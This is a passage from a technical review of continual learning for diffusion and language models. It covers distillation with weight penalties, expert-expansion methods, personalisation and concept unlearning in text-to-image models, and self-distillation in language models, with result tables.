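| Distillation | 10.1 / 2.3 | 19.1 / 3.9 | 61.2 / 16.6 | 69.0 / 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 14.3 / 5.2 | 27.7 / 9.1 | 72.6 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 penalty | 7.6 / 0.6 | 15.4 / 0.9 | 50.5 / 7.4 | 48.5 / 15.2 |
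| Training on all data together | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

Distillation with the rank-1 penalty performed best on every dataset. On ImageNet, it cut forgetting from 46.2 to 15.2 and closed about a third of the FID gap between distillation and training on all the data. The average FID rose only gradually over the twenty tasks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average fell as tasks arrived, so learning new classes apparently improved some of the old ones. The penalty added little computation, increasing the time for the ImageNet sequence from 64 hours to about 70.

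Without distillation, both penalties ended with a worse FID than fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and only a slightly better one on Fashion-MNIST. The fine-tuning result on ImageNet is suspect, so the penalties' large lead there is weak evidence in their favor. Subtracting forgetting from fine-tuning's average FID leaves 198 for tasks the model had just been trained on, so that run must have failed to learn in addition to forgetting.

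Some of the reduced forgetting on ImageNet came from learning new tasks less well. The mean FID of newly learned tasks rose from 22.8 with distillation alone to 33.3 with the rank-1 penalty added and 48.0 with the diagonal one. On the three smaller datasets, adding the rank-1 penalty did not worsen new learning.

Wang and colleagues also tried keeping two to five directions, which they estimated with an iterative algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the final FID was between 55.6 and 60.4, compared with 50.5 for the single average gradient. They suspect that the algorithm did not converge reliably. Since the comparison changes both the number of directions and how they were estimated, it can't show that one direction is best.

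### Why the two constraints work better together

A weight penalty can succeed only if some setting of the weights suits both old and new tasks. When a model that generates shirts is trained to generate coats, the penalty may confine the weights to a region where the model cannot generate coats. Training must then either fail on coats or weaken the protection for shirts. The penalty doesn't check whether the model can still generate shirts, so it can't guide the model towards a different solution that suits both tasks. Distillation can, because it tests the student on images of shirts throughout training.

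Distillation lets the weights drift far from their old values as long as the student still matches the teacher on the samples. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits this drift. Its penalty for the first task also always uses the weights and gradients from when the real images were available, rather than a reference passed from one student to the next.

Ignoring the pull of new tasks, suppose a single weight starts at 0, its best value for the first task. If imperfect replay makes each student settle 1 unit beyond its teacher, the weight reaches 4 after four handovers and 19 after nineteen. Adding a quadratic penalty centred on 0, as strong as the pull of replay, makes each student settle halfway between 0 and the point that replay alone would have reached. The weight then moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and never drifts beyond 1, however many tasks follow. In a real network, the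 penalty protects only one direction per task, and only while the quadratic remains a good approximation of the loss.

In their 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues also report that the combined method recovered abilities disrupted by a new task in fewer updates than replay or EWC alone. They connect this with meta-learning, in which a model is trained to be a good starting point for further learning. They show that the combined update points in approximately the same direction as a standard meta-learning update when the weights are close to an old optimum. The argument assumes that the weights have stayed near the old optima, which becomes harder as tasks accumulate.

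### One recent reference in few-step models

Inherited errors also occur when the data never changes. In *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to generate images in one step, then extended it to two steps and finally to three. At each stage, the student learns to produce a finished image from an additional, lower noise level. Training on that level alone makes it forget how to start from the higher ones, so its one-step images deteriorate. The noise levels correspond to tasks in continual learning.

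To prevent this, Tran and colleagues penalise changes at the noise levels from earlier stages:

$$L_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i(x_{t_k},t_k)-g_{i-1}(x_{t_k},t_k)\rVert^2$$

In this formula $g_i$ is the student at stage $i$, whose output is a finished image, and $g_{i-1}$ is a frozen copy from the previous stage. An alternative is to compare the student at each level with the version that first learned it, but this requires storing every earlier student. The triangle inequality justifies using only the latest:

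$$\lVert g_i-g_k\rVert\le\lVert g_i-g_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert g_{i-1}-g_k\rVert$$

The current loss keeps the first term small, and the previous stage's loss has already limited the second. With three stages, at most two deviations add up, which Tran and colleagues consider acceptable.

Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show the accumulation in FID, measured on images generated from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. One-step sampling scored 10.41 when the student had just learned it, 11.67 after the second stage and 12.65 after the third. Two-step sampling went from 8.63 to 10.07 in the third stage. The loss was modest compared with that of DMDv2, a method that trains all the steps together. DMDv2's three-step model scored 9.18 with three steps but 26.49 with one.

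Storing all the earlier students preserved one-step and two-step quality better, but using only the latest gave a better three-step FID. Tran and colleagues conclude that several references restrict the student too much. The penalty's weight involves a similar trade-off, though on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 3 improved the two-step model's one-step FID from 7.84 to 4.91 while barely worsening its two-step FID, from 2.19 to 2.21.

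### Streams without marked tasks

All these methods freeze the teacher or calculate a penalty when a task ends, but many real data streams don't mark task boundaries. Two related methods detect the boundaries by comparing recent data with what the model has already learned. Both keep a collection of frozen generators, called experts, and train one new expert at a time on a buffer of recent real images.

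*Task-Free Continual Generative Modelling Via Dynamic Teacher-Student Framework* (Ye and Bors, 2025) describes a method that decides whether to add an expert each time its buffer is full. It computes the FID between the buffer and images from each frozen expert. If every FID exceeds a chosen threshold, the method freezes the current expert, empties the buffer and starts a new expert. Generating images for every test would take too long with diffusion models, so each diffusion expert keeps a few real training images for the comparison.

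In *Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Learning for Lifelong Generative Modelling*, Ye, Bors and Zhang avoid the separate network that FID requires. They also keep a few real images per expert, but add light noise to both these and the new images. Each noisy image then has a Gaussian distribution, and they compare these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. This divergence can't normally exceed about 0.69, yet they choose their threshold from a range of 0 to 40, so they must be using a differently scaled version. On a stream of MNIST digits, the test added an expert when the classes changed.

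Both methods can also discard experts that duplicate others and train a single student, a variational autoencoder, on images generated by the remaining experts. In this report's terms, this is generative replay from several teachers. Because the experts stay frozen, their errors do not pass through a chain of successors, but storage grows with the number of experts.

Ye and Bors tested their method on a stream of six small image datasets, including digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. In a harder version, they split each dataset into five groups of classes. The table gives the average FID, with the number of experts in brackets.

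| Method | Six datasets | Thirty groups of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 194.0 | 195.6 |
| Randomly stored images | 154.2 | 161.3 |
| Ramapuram and colleagues' pair of autoencoders | 131.3 | 130.9 |
| Single GAN teacher | 67.7 | 112.8 |
| Ye and Bors, autoencoder experts | 102.6 (11) | 97.5 (11) |
| Ye and Bors, GAN experts | 49.0 (16) | 47.2 (11) |
| Ye and Bors, GAN experts after discarding | 43.1 (7) | 52.1 (7) |
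| Ye and Bors, diffusion experts | 42.0 (7) | not tested |

The quality of the experts mattered more than their number. Eleven autoencoders did far worse than seven GANs, and diffusion experts were only slightly better than GANs despite much longer training. Discarding experts helped on the six datasets but hurt when the stream had thirty parts. Lowering the threshold created more experts without improving the images much, because some experts learned similar data. Changing the order of the datasets changed the seven GAN experts' score from 43.1 to 54.5.

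Ye and colleagues compared their growing collection of diffusion models with a single diffusion model that replays randomly stored images. The collection's FID averaged 56.2 over four datasets split by class, compared with 84.9 for the single model. To generate an image, their method picks an expert from the collection uniformly at random. A type of image that two experts have learned will therefore appear twice as often as one that only a single expert has learned, unless the method discards the duplicate.

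Neither paper trains a diffusion student to match the experts' noise predictions, so nobody has shown that these tests suit generative distillation. The threshold would probably matter more there. If the test triggers too late, the student has already begun to lose old classes before the trainer freezes it as a teacher, but triggering too often creates unnecessary teachers, each adding another handover where errors can accumulate.

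## Adding concepts to text-to-image models

Most of the experiments so far trained small models from scratch on thousands of images per task. Users of a large pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion often want to add one thing at a time, like their own dog or a particular waterfall, from only a handful of photographs. Adding a concept this way is called personalisation.

A pretrained text-to-image model can generate far more concepts than a user will add, but the user does not have the pretraining data. Replay and distillation therefore rely on prompting the old model. The user can prompt it with "a dog" or "a red bicycle" and train the new model to preserve the outputs, but abilities that no prompt covers are unprotected and may be lost, which is the coverage error described earlier. Using separate prompts for the user's dog ("my dog") and dogs in general ("a dog") also helps keep the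 two concepts distinct, as class labels do.

With so few images, trainers often freeze the pretrained weights and learn a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W+AB$, where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. Together, $A$ and $B$ are called an adapter. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter contains 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

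### Replaying what "dog" used to mean

In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) taught a model a new subject from three to five photographs. They paired the photographs with a prompt such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own. Fine-tuning on these pairs made the model slowly forget how to generate other dogs, a problem they call language drift. Its images of the subject could also lose variety and repeat the poses in the photographs.

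Their remedy is the prior-preservation loss. The frozen pretrained model generates about 1,000 images from the prompt "a dog", and these join the training data. Written for noise prediction, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\text{“a [V] dog”})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon'-\varepsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_s,s,\text{“a dog”})\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde{x}_s$ is a noisy generated dog. The target in the second term is the noise actually drawn, not the frozen model's prediction, so this is generative replay for a single class. Ruiz and colleagues found that it countered both problems. With $\lambda$ at 1, training took about five minutes on one A100 graphics card.

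DreamBooth adds one subject to a pretrained model and uses that pretrained model to generate the replay images. When a user adds a second subject and then a third, the replay images come from a model that has already trained on replay images.

### A penalty on weights already in use

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Diffusion*, tested such sequences with ten celebrity faces and with ten waterfalls. Their method, C-LoRA, trains a new adapter for each concept and adds it to the earlier ones. It changes only the layers through which the text influences the image, and each adapter has 0.09% as many parameters as the denoising network. To protect earlier concepts, it penalises changes to weights that previous adapters have already altered:

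$$L_{\text{forget}}=\Big\lVert\,\Big|\sum_{k<n}A_kB_k\Big|\odot A_nB_n\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If earlier concepts changed a weight by 0.5 in total, changing it by a further 0.2 adds a penalty of $(0.5\times0.2)^2=0.01$, while changing an untouched weight adds none. The absolute value is taken after the sum, so earlier changes of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, and changing that weight again also adds no penalty.

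The table shows the distance between generated and real images after training on the tenth concept, measured as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between their features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Lower values are better.

| Method | Faces | Waterfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the text layers | 7.72 | 5.04 |
| Generative replay | 17.34 | 14.83 |
| EWC | 4.64 | 4.61 |
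| Successive adapters, no penalty | 5.57 | 4.44 |
| Textual Inversion | 2.98 | 3.84 |
| C-LoRA | 2.04 | 2.82 |

Generative replay was more than twice as bad as no protection. Artefacts appeared in the early concepts, later models trained on them, and the damage grew, which Smith and colleagues call a "snowball" effect. They cite this as a reason to avoid replay for distillation too, but they did not test having the student match the old model's predictions, the change that made replay work in Masip and colleagues' experiments.

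Textual Inversion learns only a new word vector and leaves the network unchanged, so it cannot forget. It captures fine detail less well, which makes it a useful minimum baseline, but C-LoRA performed worse than it across 50 concepts. Jha, Yang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Mining Your Own Secrets* that this is because the simplest way to reduce C-LoRA's penalty is to push adapter weights towards zero. In their runs, the penalty fell throughout training on the second concept, and the model lost most of what it had learned about the first.

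### Who teaches, and on what

Three personalisation methods use distillation, each with different inputs. *Create Your World* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Lifelong Text-to-Image Diffusion Model (L²DM). Jha and colleagues propose diffusion scores consolidation (DSC). *Towards Lifelong Few-Shot Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes LFS-Diffusion.

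| | L²DM | DSC | LFS-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Model before the new concept | Adapter just trained on the new concept, and a random older adapter | Model before the new concept |
| Prompts | Earlier added concepts | The new concept, one older concept and a general one | 20 prompts about ordinary objects of related kinds |
| Noisy inputs | Generated images of earlier concepts, at random noise levels | Photographs of the new concept, at random noise levels | 25 states on the teacher's path from pure noise to an image |
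| What the student matches | Noise predictions | Noise predictions and class probabilities | Noise predictions |

L²DM is closest to generative distillation, but it also trains on the same generated images with the ordinary loss and, like DreamBooth, on class images from the original Stable Diffusion. To choose replay images, it generates several candidates for each stored prompt and selects for similarity to the original photographs, whose CLIP features it keeps, and for difference from the other generated images.

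Sun and colleagues added a dog, a toy duck, a cat, a backpack and a teddy bear in turn. They measured image alignment, the CLIP similarity between generated images and the user's photographs. Alignment for earlier concepts fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points with L²DM, 4.9 with fine-tuning of the same 1.7 million parameters, and 3.0 when *Learning without Forgetting* was added to fine-tuning. Final alignment was 80.4% with L²DM, 78.3% with fine-tuning alone and 79.1% with *Learning without Forgetting* added. Training took 500 steps per concept, plus the time to generate 200 class images and the replay candidates.

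It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from matching predictions. Sun and colleagues tested the method without the distillation term but judged the result by sample images. In these images, replay alone kept the dog's colours better than no protection did, and the full method kept more of the dog's details.

### Two adapters and one photograph

Like JDCL, DSC uses two teachers, but its student sees only photographs of the new concept. If the new concept is a toy, DSC first trains an adapter on the toy, then starts the student from that adapter. At each step, a randomly chosen older adapter, such as one for a pair of sunglasses, serves as the second teacher. The student and both teachers predict the noise in a noisy photograph of the toy under three prompts: the toy, the sunglasses and a general concept.

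The student matches these predictions. It also matches class probabilities computed from them. If $e_i$ is a network's squared error in predicting the noise under prompt $i$, the probability that the picture shows concept $i$ is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(-e_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(-e_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. The prompt that best helps the network to remove the noise gets the highest probability.

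In Jha and colleagues' algorithm as written, the student must match both teachers under every prompt. The sunglasses adapter was never trained on the toy, and the toy adapter may have begun to forget the sunglasses, so the student's best compromise is again to average a good noise prediction with a worse one. The photograph also doesn't show sunglasses.

The results suggest that these handicaps are real. Jha and colleagues tested six everyday objects and ten waterfalls. In the table, backward transfer measures how the distance for earlier concepts has changed since the model learned them. Zero means no change, and more negative values mean more forgetting.

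| Method | Objects: MMD | Backward transfer | Waterfalls: MMD | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one adapter | 176.4 | −118.6 | 92.6 | −112.8 |
| C-LoRA | 117.2 | −107.5 | 68.8 | −16.5 |
| DSC | 198.5 | −105.8 | 73.2 | −72.1 |
| EWC | 105.1 | −99.3 | 44.5 | −43.1 |
| EWC with class probabilities | 102.8 | −102.5 | 38.4 | −5.6 |
| DSC and EWC | 98.0 | −94.6 | 57.8 | −5.9 |
| DSC and EWC with class probabilities | 94.1 | −92.4 | 36.1 | −3.9 |

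Distillation alone had a worse final distance than C-LoRA on both sequences, and on the objects it was also worse than plain fine-tuning. Distillation combined with EWC and the class probabilities did best, but EWC and the class probabilities gave most of the improvement on their own. On the waterfalls, adding DSC to plain EWC greatly reduced forgetting but worsened the final distance from 44.5 to 57.8.

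The ranking is different for image alignment, where DSC alone scored 73.4% on the objects, as good as any adapter method, while fine-tuning scored 61.3%. Alignment averages the similarity of individual images, whereas MMD compares whole sets of images, so DSC may have produced recognisable objects with too little variety.

DSC requires considerable computation because three networks each process three prompts. With six concepts, an iteration took 5.7 seconds, compared with 0.8 for C-LoRA. With 50, C-LoRA took 3.8 seconds, while DSC's time had barely changed. DSC also has to keep every old adapter, because using only the latest as the second teacher did not preserve the earlier concepts well enough. Jha and colleagues also ran a sequence of 50 concepts, but used EWC and class probabilities rather than distillation.

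### Keeping compressed photographs instead

A user has few photographs of their own, so storing them is an obvious alternative to using a teacher. Stable Diffusion works on latents, compressed versions of images that a frozen encoder produces, and storing these takes much less space. The thesis *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) compares storing latents with storing images. A latent takes about 64 kilobytes and an image about 3 megabytes, so 480 latents fit in the space of ten images.

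The test added five concepts one at a time, beginning with a dog, and repeated each run ten times. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, in image alignment for the earlier concepts. Diversity is the Vendi score, which is 1 when all the images are alike.

| Method | Forgetting | Final alignment, dog | Diversity, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 16.2 | 63.6% | 1.13 |
| 10 stored images | 13.6 | 65.6% | 1.17 |
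| 480 stored latents | 4.8 | 77.6% | 1.66 |
| 480 latents, replaying the most similar | 18.5 | 64.6% | 1.10 |
| Joint training | 0.3 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

Latent replay preserved both the particular dog and the variety of dogs in general, while the other sequential methods mostly produced the newest concept when prompted for a dog. Larger buffers reduced forgetting further, to 2.2 points with 4,800 latents and 7.3 points with 100 images.

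However, each concept had only 8 to 15 photographs. When the fifth concept arrived, the first four had at most 60 in total, so a buffer of 480 could hold each one several times with different prompts. The ten-image buffer held two or three per concept. The experiment therefore roughly compared keeping all the data with keeping a small part of it. Sixty latents would take less than 4 megabytes, so distillation again saves no storage. But storing latents would not satisfy privacy rules that forbid keeping photographs, because the model's decoder turns them back into recognisable pictures.

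Replaying the latents most similar to the new photographs was worse than fine-tuning. Because of that similarity, these latents do the least to cover the other old examples.

### What the model could do before

All the scores from C-LoRA onwards measure only concepts the user added, so they would not change if the model had lost an earlier ability, such as drawing horses. Sun and colleagues replay class images to protect earlier knowledge, and Jha and colleagues include a general prompt, but neither group's scores measure how much of that knowledge survives.

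In LFS-Diffusion, after the user adds a particular cat, the teacher receives a prompt about ordinary cats and denoises from pure noise in 25 steps. At each step, the student receives the teacher's current noisy image and learns to match its noise prediction. The student therefore trains on states that the teacher's sampler visits, as the chain rule for KL divergence requires. When the student instead followed its own path and learned to match the teacher's noisy images, errors built up into artefacts.

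After adding five new objects to the model, Song, Yang and colleagues prompted it for ordinary objects of the same kinds and measured text alignment, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt. It was 0.811 with distillation, 0.800 without it, 0.802 with *Learning without Forgetting* and 0.771 when DreamBooth fine-tuned all the weights. The gain from distillation is small, and text alignment is poorly suited to the problem because the pictures would still match the word "cat" even if every cat the model drew had turned into the user's cat. A diversity score would be more informative. The 100 test prompts also cover only objects similar to the new ones, so they are a limited test of general ability.

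Training took nine minutes per concept, two less than ordinary fine-tuning with 200 stored class images, which distillation made unnecessary.

LFS-Diffusion also retained the added concepts well. Image alignment fell 4.3% over the sequence, compared with 10.2% for fine-tuning the text layers. Much of this retention comes from another component, which keeps one latent per concept and starts sampling from a noisy version of it. Without that component, alignment for the chair fell from 0.846 to 0.718. Image alignment measures similarity to the training photographs, so starting from one of them is a considerable advantage.

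### Removing concepts one after another

Sometimes the task is to remove a concept for reasons of copyright, privacy or safety. The previous model, which serves as the teacher, can still generate that concept, so the student should imitate it on everything except that concept.

George and colleagues resolve this by giving the two networks different prompts. To remove apples, the teacher first generates an image from a prompt such as "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board". The program adds noise, the student receives the apple prompt, and the teacher receives a replacement, such as "a sliced red fruit on a wooden cutting board". For images of neighbouring concepts, both receive the same prompt. Leaving out the weights, the two distillation terms are

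$$\lVert\varepsilon_T(x_t,t,p_{\text{safe}})-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p_{\text{removed}})\rVert^2+\lVert\varepsilon_T(x'_s,s,p_{\text{near}})-\varepsilon_\theta(x'_s,s,p_{\text{near}})\rVert^2$$

The method selects both the replacement and the neighbours by giving the teacher the same noisy inputs under two prompts and measuring how much its predictions differ. It chooses the closest concepts in both cases, because the closest replacement requires the smallest change and the closest neighbours are the most likely to degrade. Training uses only noise levels 0 to 600 out of 1,000, so neither term applies to the student under the heaviest noise, where fine-tuning did the most damage in Zając and colleagues' small models.

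One study removed ten concepts, including Pikachu, Van Gogh's style and bananas, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in five different orders, and used a vision-language model to judge the images. Each table cell gives the success rate after one removal and after ten.

| Method | Removed concept absent | Related concepts kept | General concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANT | 98% / 100% | 49% / 0% | 75% / 0% |
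| Concept Ablation | 95% / 90% | 73% / 34% | 84% / 34% |
| DUGE | 96% / 74% | 70% / 62% | 85% / 73% |
| George and colleagues' method | 99% / 90% | 84% / 72% | 89% / 87% |

The first column means little on its own, since ANT scored perfectly by destroying the model. DUGE, from *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025), is designed for sequences of removals and tries to keep each model close to the previous one. It preserved much more than ANT, but a quarter of the concepts it was meant to remove were still recognisable.

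George and colleagues' method left general ability almost intact after ten removals, and the damage was mostly to concepts related to the removed ones. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its benchmark, which tests other styles separately from objects such as cats after a cartoon style is removed. An average over all retained concepts would hide the difference between related and unrelated ones.

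In an ablation, the model kept 61% of related concepts with distillation on neighbours but no penalty on weight changes, 39% with the penalty but no such distillation, and 74% with both. Choosing replacements and neighbours by CLIP similarity instead of the teacher's predictions gave 61%. Each removal took about an hour on three H100 GPUs. Artistic styles were harder to remove cleanly than objects because many other images share a style's features.

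### When deletions come undone

*Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is about deleting individual training images rather than concepts. For example, a model that has memorised one photograph of a dog should stop reproducing it but still generate dogs. Jeong, Kim and colleagues observed that later deletions could partly reverse an earlier one by changing the weights.

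Matching the whole model as it stood after each deletion would prevent this but also obstruct later changes. They therefore record only the direction of the change. For a noisy version of the deleted image, let $y^-$ and $y^+$ be the model's predictions before and after deletion, and let $d=y^+-y^-$. If the current prediction is $y$, the penalty is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;-\frac{(y-y^+)\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert}\right)^2$$

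In one dimension, suppose deletion moved a prediction from 0.2 to 0.5. Moving back to 0.4 then incurs a penalty of 0.01, while moving further to 0.6 incurs none. In higher dimensions, changes perpendicular to $d$ also incur no penalty.

One study deleted 50 images one at a time from a model of celebrity faces. For each deleted image, it added noise, had the model restore the image, and measured how closely the result resembled the original. It also computed FID to test the model's general output.

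| Method | Similarity to deleted images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 0.860 | 20.4 |
| NegGrad | 0.113 | 441.5 |
| ReTrack | 0.411 | 31.5 |
| ReTrack with the penalty | 0.397 | 25.5 |

NegGrad, like ANT, removed its targets by ruining the generator. Adding the penalty to ReTrack improved both scores, but the differences were smaller than the variation between the three runs (standard deviations of about 0.07 for similarity and 6 to 10 for FID). The gains on CIFAR-10 were even smaller. Image quality remained worse than after fine-tuning on the retained images, although that fine-tuning barely deleted anything.

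The method needs no frozen copy of the model and keeps a fixed number of records no matter how many requests arrive. But each record includes noisy versions of an image that someone asked to have deleted, and a version with only light noise would still show the image.

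## Language models taught by their earlier versions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. A student can match a frozen teacher's probabilities, just as a diffusion student matches its teacher's noise predictions. In *LAMOL* (2020), Sun, Ho and Lee had a language model generate its own practice examples of earlier tasks. *Distill and Replay*, from the same year, combined this kind of replay with learning from a teacher.

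### Keeping the prompts and regenerating the answers

Li and colleagues call their version condition-anchored distillation. After each task, the trainer keeps a small set of prompts, the anchors, and discards the answers. When the next task begins, the frozen teacher writes a new answer $\tilde y$ to each saved prompt $c$. Training adds to the ordinary loss on new data a term that compares the two models at every token $s$ of these answers:

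$$\sum_s \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid c,\tilde y_{<s})\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,\tilde y_{<s})\big)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $\tilde y_{<s}$ is the part of the answer before token $s$.

The method also works for masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The share of hidden tokens, $t$, serves as the noise level. For each regenerated answer, the program draws $t$ at random, hides each token with that probability and gives both models the same masked text. The loss is the sum of the KL divergences at the hidden positions, divided by $t$ times the answer's length. Without the division by $t$, lightly masked answers would count for less because they have fewer hidden tokens.

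The main test used a masked diffusion model with 219 million parameters. It learned four tasks of four facts each, in one order and then in reverse, and the trainer kept 64 of each task's 120 prompts. Li and colleagues measured the loss on prompts with new wording and defined forgetting as the average rise in an earlier task's loss since the model learned it.

| Method | Forward: final loss | Forgetting | Reverse: final loss | Forgetting |
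|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.927 | 2.591 | 2.168 | 1.997 |
| Replay of regenerated answers | 1.321 | 0.887 | 0.906 | 0.255 |
| Replay of stored real answers | 1.138 | 0.379 | 1.102 | 0.070 |
| Condition-anchored distillation | 1.114 | 0.674 | 0.891 | 0.505 |
| Joint training | 0.805 | – | 0.805 | – |

Distillation closed 85% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training with the tasks in forward order, and 94% in reverse order. The distilled model also learned the last task better than the fine-tuned model did. But plain replay of the regenerated answers achieved most of this improvement, and in reverse order it led to less forgetting than distillation. Using stored real answers led to the least forgetting in both orders, though in reverse order that model learned the last task poorly.

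### What the probabilities add

In the table, each method's teacher changes from task to task, so the regenerated answers differ too. To isolate the effect of the probabilities, Li and colleagues ran a two-task test in which replay and distillation used the same teacher, the same answers and the same training schedule. The methods differed only in their training target, which was the teacher's chosen token for replay and its full probabilities for distillation. Distillation ended with a lower loss (0.237 versus 0.291) and did better with all three random seeds.

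That is a reduction of about a fifth, a much smaller gain than the same change brought in the image experiments of Masip and colleagues. A likely reason is that replayed text need not carry any sampler error. If the teacher draws a token $y$ from its own probabilities, the student's average loss on that token is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(p_T\Vert p_\theta)+H(p_T)$$

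The entropy $H(p_T)$ does not depend on the student, so replay and distillation push the student in the same direction on average, and differ only in that replay is noisier. Replay adds nothing like the blur that few-step sampling adds to images.

Replay and distillation are not equivalent when the teacher always picks its most probable token, as it did in these experiments. If the teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60% and "physician" 40%, replay trains the student towards 100% "doctor", while distillation trains it towards the 60/40 split.

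Distillation also helped ordinary left-to-right models, though unevenly. On the same four tasks, it lowered the final loss by 0.902 in the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model family. In the 1.7-billion version, the reduction was 0.133 with a standard error of 0.170, so it may be due to chance. On a sequence of question answering, summarising and creative writing, the smaller Qwen3's final loss was 3.594 with distillation, 3.973 with replay and 3.959 with fine-tuning. The masked diffusion model forgot almost nothing on that sequence, even with fine-tuning.

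### When the loss improves and the answers do not

In the four-fact test, no method produced an answer that matched the reference exactly. A loss of 2.927 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 5%, and a loss of 1.114 to roughly 33%, which is a large improvement. But at 33% per token, the chance of generating a ten-token answer word for word is still only about 1 in 70,000.

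Li and colleagues found a clearer warning in arithmetic. They trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, then on summarising and creative writing. They measured how many final answers were still correct and how often the model still put the required marker before its answer.

| Model | Correct after learning GSM8K | Correct at the end: fine-tuning | Correct at the end: distillation | Marker kept: fine-tuning | Marker kept: distillation |
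|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 26.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 0.4% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 46.2% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 0.3% | 89.4% |

The students still wrote answers that looked like solutions, but they lost much of their ability to do the arithmetic. At 0.6 billion parameters, distillation helped with two seeds and hurt with the third. At 1.7 billion, it was worse than no protection with every seed. In an older run, a 4-billion-parameter model still got 74.3% correct with distillation and 8.4% without it. Li and colleagues did not repeat that run with the full-parameter training used for the other models, and they do not count it as evidence for that setting.

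Loss averaged over tokens can hide such a failure. If a solution has 100 tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each token right with 99.5% probability gets the whole solution right 61% of the time. At 99% per token, that falls to 37%, yet the average loss differs by only 0.005. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy connecting words, so a model can also predict these well and still get the calculations wrong.

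That does not explain why distillation made the larger model worse. One possible cause is the quality of the teacher's solutions. The teacher got more than half of the test problems wrong, so some of the solutions it regenerated were probably wrong too, and the program cut them off at 128 tokens. Another possible cause is the small sample of arithmetic, which had only 64 prompts. No experiment tests these causes separately.

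Results were better on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying opinions, completing code and answering science questions. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, distillation used only 50 saved prompts in total. The final score averaged 64.5 with distillation, 62.6 with stored examples and 59.7 with fine-tuning, and scores on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 1.8, 4.1 and 7.2 points respectively. These scores come from answers the model wrote, so distillation can preserve usable ability. The strongest rival, which replayed model-written answers selected by comparing them with the real ones, scored 62.7 with an average drop of 4.1 points. But it chose from answers to all the old prompts, while distillation used only its saved ones, so the comparison cannot show how much the probabilities contributed.

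### Training on text the student writes

In the methods described so far, the teacher generates the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates it and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The main attraction is that the student trains on its own mistakes, which counters exposure bias, the build-up of errors that also affects diffusion samplers.

Whether the teacher or the student writes the text also affects which failures show up in the loss. Suppose the teacher writes formal and casual replies equally often, and the student has stopped writing casual ones. On the teacher's text, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p_T\Vert p_\theta)$ is infinite, because the student gives half the replies zero probability. On the student's text, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\Vert p_T)$ is only $\ln 2$, about 0.69, and none of the samples is casual. Student text is therefore useful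 for correcting replies the student still writes, but poor for restoring the kinds it has dropped.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) teaches the student new tasks using text it writes itself. The teacher is the current model with an expert's example answer added to its prompt, rather than a copy saved to protect old abilities. The student is given only the question, writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. On a test of calling software tools, the original model solved 42% of problems without the examples and all of them with the examples. The prompted model's predictions also stayed closer to the original's than a fine-tuned model's did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26), which gave reason to expect less forgetting.

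Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on one skill at a time. Each table cell gives accuracy on the new skill, then the average score on six tests of general ability.

| Method | Science questions | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then distillation from the original model | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
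| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

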